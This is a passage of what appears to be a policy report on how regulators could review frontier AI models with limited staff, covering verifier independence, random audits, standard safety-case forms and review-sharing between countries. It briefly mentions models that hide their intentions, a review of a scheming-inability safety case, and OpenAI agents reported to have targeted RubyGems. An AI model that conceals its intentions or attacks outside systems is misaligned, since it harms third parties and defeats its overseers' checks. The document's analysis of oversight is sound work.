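A company that chooses and pays its auditor can choose a lenient one. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private firms to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues found that these auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In a two-year experiment, the researchers assigned auditors to some plants at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied, and the plants cut their pollution.

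The FRONTIER Act adopts only part of that design. The government could order a further assessment to check a verifier's findings, much like the repeated measurements in Gujarat, and could revoke the licence of a verifier that missed serious problems. But each developer would still choose its own verifier. Assigning verifiers at random and paying them from a common fund would fix this and let METR take part without breaking its rule against accepting cash from AI companies.

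The Federation of American Scientists proposes avoiding developers' money. It would have the Defense Department appoint some of its federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, to assess frontier models under Executive Order 14409. The centres are private non-profits that work almost entirely for the government, and their agreements restrict outside work. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. An extra assessor adds time and cost, but the centres already have defence contracts, secure facilities and technical staff. They suit the order well because it concerns cyber capabilities, which they have studied for years. They would probably have more trouble judging whether a model hides its intentions.

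Contracts can also give a developer control over what the public reads. Anthropic could veto METR's review of Opus 4.6, for example. METR negotiated better terms for the Frontier Risk Report on four companies. The companies had no right to approve the public report and saw a draft a week before publication only as a courtesy. However, each could redact its non-public information and, until it had approved the use of that information, could drop out without any announcement. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions, partly because its work depends on good relations with developers.

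The right to leave silently is probably the worst of these terms. Readers can allow for a disclosed redaction, but they would never learn that a fifth company had taken part and withdrawn. A law can remove that option. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time. The developer would have to publish a redacted copy within 30 days, and officials could challenge excessive redactions.

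### Choosing what to review closely

Reviewers can also save time by examining fewer things, most simply by ignoring everything below a set threshold. Thresholds based on computing power are easy to apply, but they miss small models with dangerous abilities. In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) propose that a safety claim get close review if the model used enough computing power or if the paper reports any test for certain dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons. The second condition catches small models, but it could discourage developers from running such tests.

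Thresholds based on company size miss a developer that spends billions on research but sells almost nothing. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government could raise the thresholds but not lower them. If cheaper training methods let smaller companies build dangerous models, only Congress could bring those companies under the rules.

Choosing audits at random makes them harder to avoid. In 2003 Brazil began choosing municipalities by public lottery and auditing how they had spent federal money. Avis, Ferraz and Finan found that a past audit reduced later corruption by about 8%, mainly because officials feared legal consequences more. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, compared with thousands of Brazilian municipalities. If a regulator examined one of five at random each year, a company would wait five years on average between audits, and by then its models would have changed completely.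 It makes more sense to review every company and choose at random which claims to check in depth. This can still miss a serious flaw, so the claims that would be most dangerous if false need a higher chance of selection.

A regulator can also check companies less closely if they promise good behaviour. According to Martino Lena, companies that sign the EU's code of practice are presumed to comply with the AI Act. This lets the AI Office spend more time on companies that haven't signed, but a signature is weak evidence of what happens inside a company. OpenAI signed the code, but independent researchers were the ones who revealed that its agents had targeted RubyGems. The code also lets developers decide what information is relevant, so a company can meet it while disclosing little. Lighter checks are easier to defend if a company earns them by passing a thorough review and loses them after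 a serious incident.

### Standard forms

The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case spent much of their time working out what it covered. A standard form would make the developer do that work. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends most of the items below, and the numbered list of claims comes from Vishwarupe and colleagues.

| Part of the form | What the reviewer no longer has to do |
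|---|---|
| The document's purpose and the decision it supports | Guess whether the company relied on it |
| Definitions of the harm and of the system | Write definitions that the company may reject |
| A numbered list of claims, with the evidence each one needs | Search the text for claims and match them to test results |
| How long the argument stays valid, and what would end it | Work out whether it still applies to a newer model |
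| Changes since the last version | Reread what hasn't changed |

The list of changes saves reading time. If a developer changes 66 pages of a 186-page report, reading only those pages at ten minutes each takes 11 hours instead of 31. Those 20 hours are a small saving compared with the 620 hours the DeepMind reviewers spent, so the definitions and the list of claims probably matter more. If they saved a fifth of the work, that would be 124 hours.

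Vishwarupe and colleagues would also limit what a company can conclude from evidence that outsiders can't check. Their proposal is for NeurIPS conference papers, but it would work for developers' submissions too. A claim gets full weight if the evidence is public, and slightly less if independent reviewers have examined it in confidence. If even confidential review is impossible, the claim can appear as background but can't support a conclusion that the model is safe to release. This would save reviewers from long arguments about tests they will never see.

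Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points in a model's development where companies make value judgements, such as how to score a refusal in a test of dangerous abilities. Each company would record and explain its choice at every point. An official could then compare the companies' choices and notice an unusual one without reading every system card in full.

Filling in forms can become a paperwork exercise, as the Nimrod aircraft's safety case did. Forms are also easiest to design for facts that hardly need checking. The Great American AI Act would have created a federal template for describing AI models, but the fields in its summary include the model's name, release date and supported languages. A useful form has to require the difficult information, and reviewers have to be able to return it if it is incomplete.

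A developer may also leave an important change off its list. Boeing presented MCAS as part of an older system, and it could still have ticked "no new function" on a form. Comparing the two versions of the document won't reveal a change to the model that the developer never wrote down. The FRONTIER Act would at least have the government, rather than the developer, define which changes to a model count as substantial.

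### Sharing reviews

If two institutes each review every model, they need twice as many reviewers as one. Britain and the United States have an agreement to share research and model testing, according to Transformer, and in late 2024 their institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. They could save more time by dividing the work. If one tested for cyber risks and the other for biological risks, each could rely on the other's experts instead of hiring its own.

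The dispute over Mythos 5.1 shows the weakness of this plan. A government that relies on an ally to test for cyber risks can't quickly resume its own testing if the ally withdraws. Each institute would therefore need to keep a few people in every important field, which would reduce the saving.

One country can also accept a review that another has already done. Since 2019, American and European regulators have generally relied on each other's inspections of medicine factories, which frees inspectors to visit factories elsewhere. They still decide separately which medicines to approve. AI reviewers could likewise share test results and make their own judgements about risk. Those judgements will differ anyway. Under the FRONTIER Act, for instance, a model's risk would be acceptable if its expected benefits outweighed it, and another country may not accept that trade-off.

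Reusing a review also spreads its mistakes. Other countries' aviation authorities had relied heavily on the FAA's approval of the 737 MAX, and after the crashes Europe's regulator insisted on its own examination of the design. A sensible compromise is to repeat a small random share of an ally's tests, which takes little effort and would reveal careless work.

Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories, as Martino Lena notes. The American nuclear regulator has done something similar for decades, with at least two resident inspectors at each power plant. An inspector on site can ask a question and get the answer the same day, and may notice problems that never reach a written report. But three people at each of five developers would take 15 of the EU safety unit's 36 staff. People who work beside a company's employees may also start to think like them. The nuclear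 regulator limits this by moving its inspectors after seven years at most, and AI inspectors could rotate much sooner. The developers, most of which are American, might also not let EU officials in.

### Ranking the remedies

The table lists the remedies from fastest to slowest. The timings and the costs to the reviewing body are rough judgements.

| Remedy | Speed | Cost | Shortage it relieves |
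|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of claims to check in depth | Weeks | Very low | Hours |
| Lighter checks for companies that sign a code | Weeks | Very low, but with a high risk of missing problems | Hours |
| Standard forms | Months | Low | Hours |
| Sharing test results with allies | Months | Low | Hours and expertise |
| Teams inside laboratories | Months, if developers agree | High, mostly in staff | Hours and some expertise, but worsens headcount |
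| Federally funded research centres | About a year | Moderate | Headcount, and expertise in cybersecurity |
| User fees | One to two years, since most need a new law | Low, because developers pay | Headcount, and expertise if the body can raise pay |
| Licensed private verifiers | Two years or more | Moderate, for licensing and spot checks | Headcount for routine checks, but little expertise at first |
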